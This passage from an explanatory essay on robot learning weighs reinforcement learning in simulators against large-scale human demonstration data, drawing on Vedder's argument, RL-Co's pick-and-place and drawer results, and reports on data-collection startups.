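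*Reticulating Splines*, a post from a graduate course on control, argues that nobody knows in general how realistic a simulator has to be. In its example from autonomous driving, a simple, inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a more accurate one. The answer for a drone probably depends on the manoeuvre, because wind matters more when the drone passes close to a post than when it crosses an open field.

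Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their city simulator leaves out satellite-positioning errors, weather and moving obstacles, and that they have not verified how reliable their system is in real flight. A policy also can't practice slowing down for people in a simulator that has none, however well the judge interprets the instruction.

### More practice or better demonstrations

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), Vedder argues that robots will follow the same path as language models. Developers first trained language models to imitate text from the internet, then selected better text, then turned to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He claims that imitation left the models confident when they were wrong and likely to treat their own earlier mistakes as evidence. He says training on outcomes mostly removed these faults.

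He places robots somewhere between the first two stages. He considers it untenable for people to correct a policy on every new task until it is reliable, as DAgger requires, and instead proposes large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in a traditional simulator built with real data. Stanford's lecture notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describe the simplest version of this approach, in which engineers adjust the simulator's settings until it matches real measurements. The RL-Co team tuned its simulated arm this way until the gripper stayed within about two centimetres of a recorded real movement.

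The comparison with language models is weakest for the simulator, because a grasp that works in simulation may slip on a real object, whereas a correct answer to a mathematics problem in training is also correct in use. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that the company Figure trained a humanoid robot to walk in simulation and transferred the policy to the real robot unchanged, but that this approach works less well for many other tasks.

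Others put demonstrations first. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data* reports that most roboticists expect to need an internet-sized collection of data on everyday tasks. Working robots could eventually record much of it, but Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because robots need a lot of data before they can do useful work.

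Collecting that much data no longer looks impossible for robot arms. Maniformer, a Chinese company, says it has collected over a million hours of real-world data since February, according to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a 2026 robotics conference. The company pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with handheld grippers. At that rate, a million hours would cost about $12 million in wages. ChinaTalk also found that roboticists still disagree about how to build general-purpose robots, despite progress in reinforcement learning.

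Vedder also begins with imitation, so the two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. RL-Co's results support starting there. When the team skipped the SFT stage, the policy never succeeded on the real pick-and-place task, and its success rate in simulation was still near zero after several million steps. Results on the drawer task support Vedder's view of what should come next. Even with up to 200 real demonstrations, neither form of SFT clearly beat RL-Co trained on far fewer. On the pick-and-place task, where SFT on real demonstrations already reached 71.9%, practice added less than ten percentage points.

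Practice in simulation best suits drone manoeuvres such as S-shaped bypassing, because a program can score them from the positions of the drone and the posts. Keeping a comfortable distance from a stranger is harder to score. A careful pilot can demonstrate it without defining what distance is comfortable, but someone has to stand beside the route during the flight.
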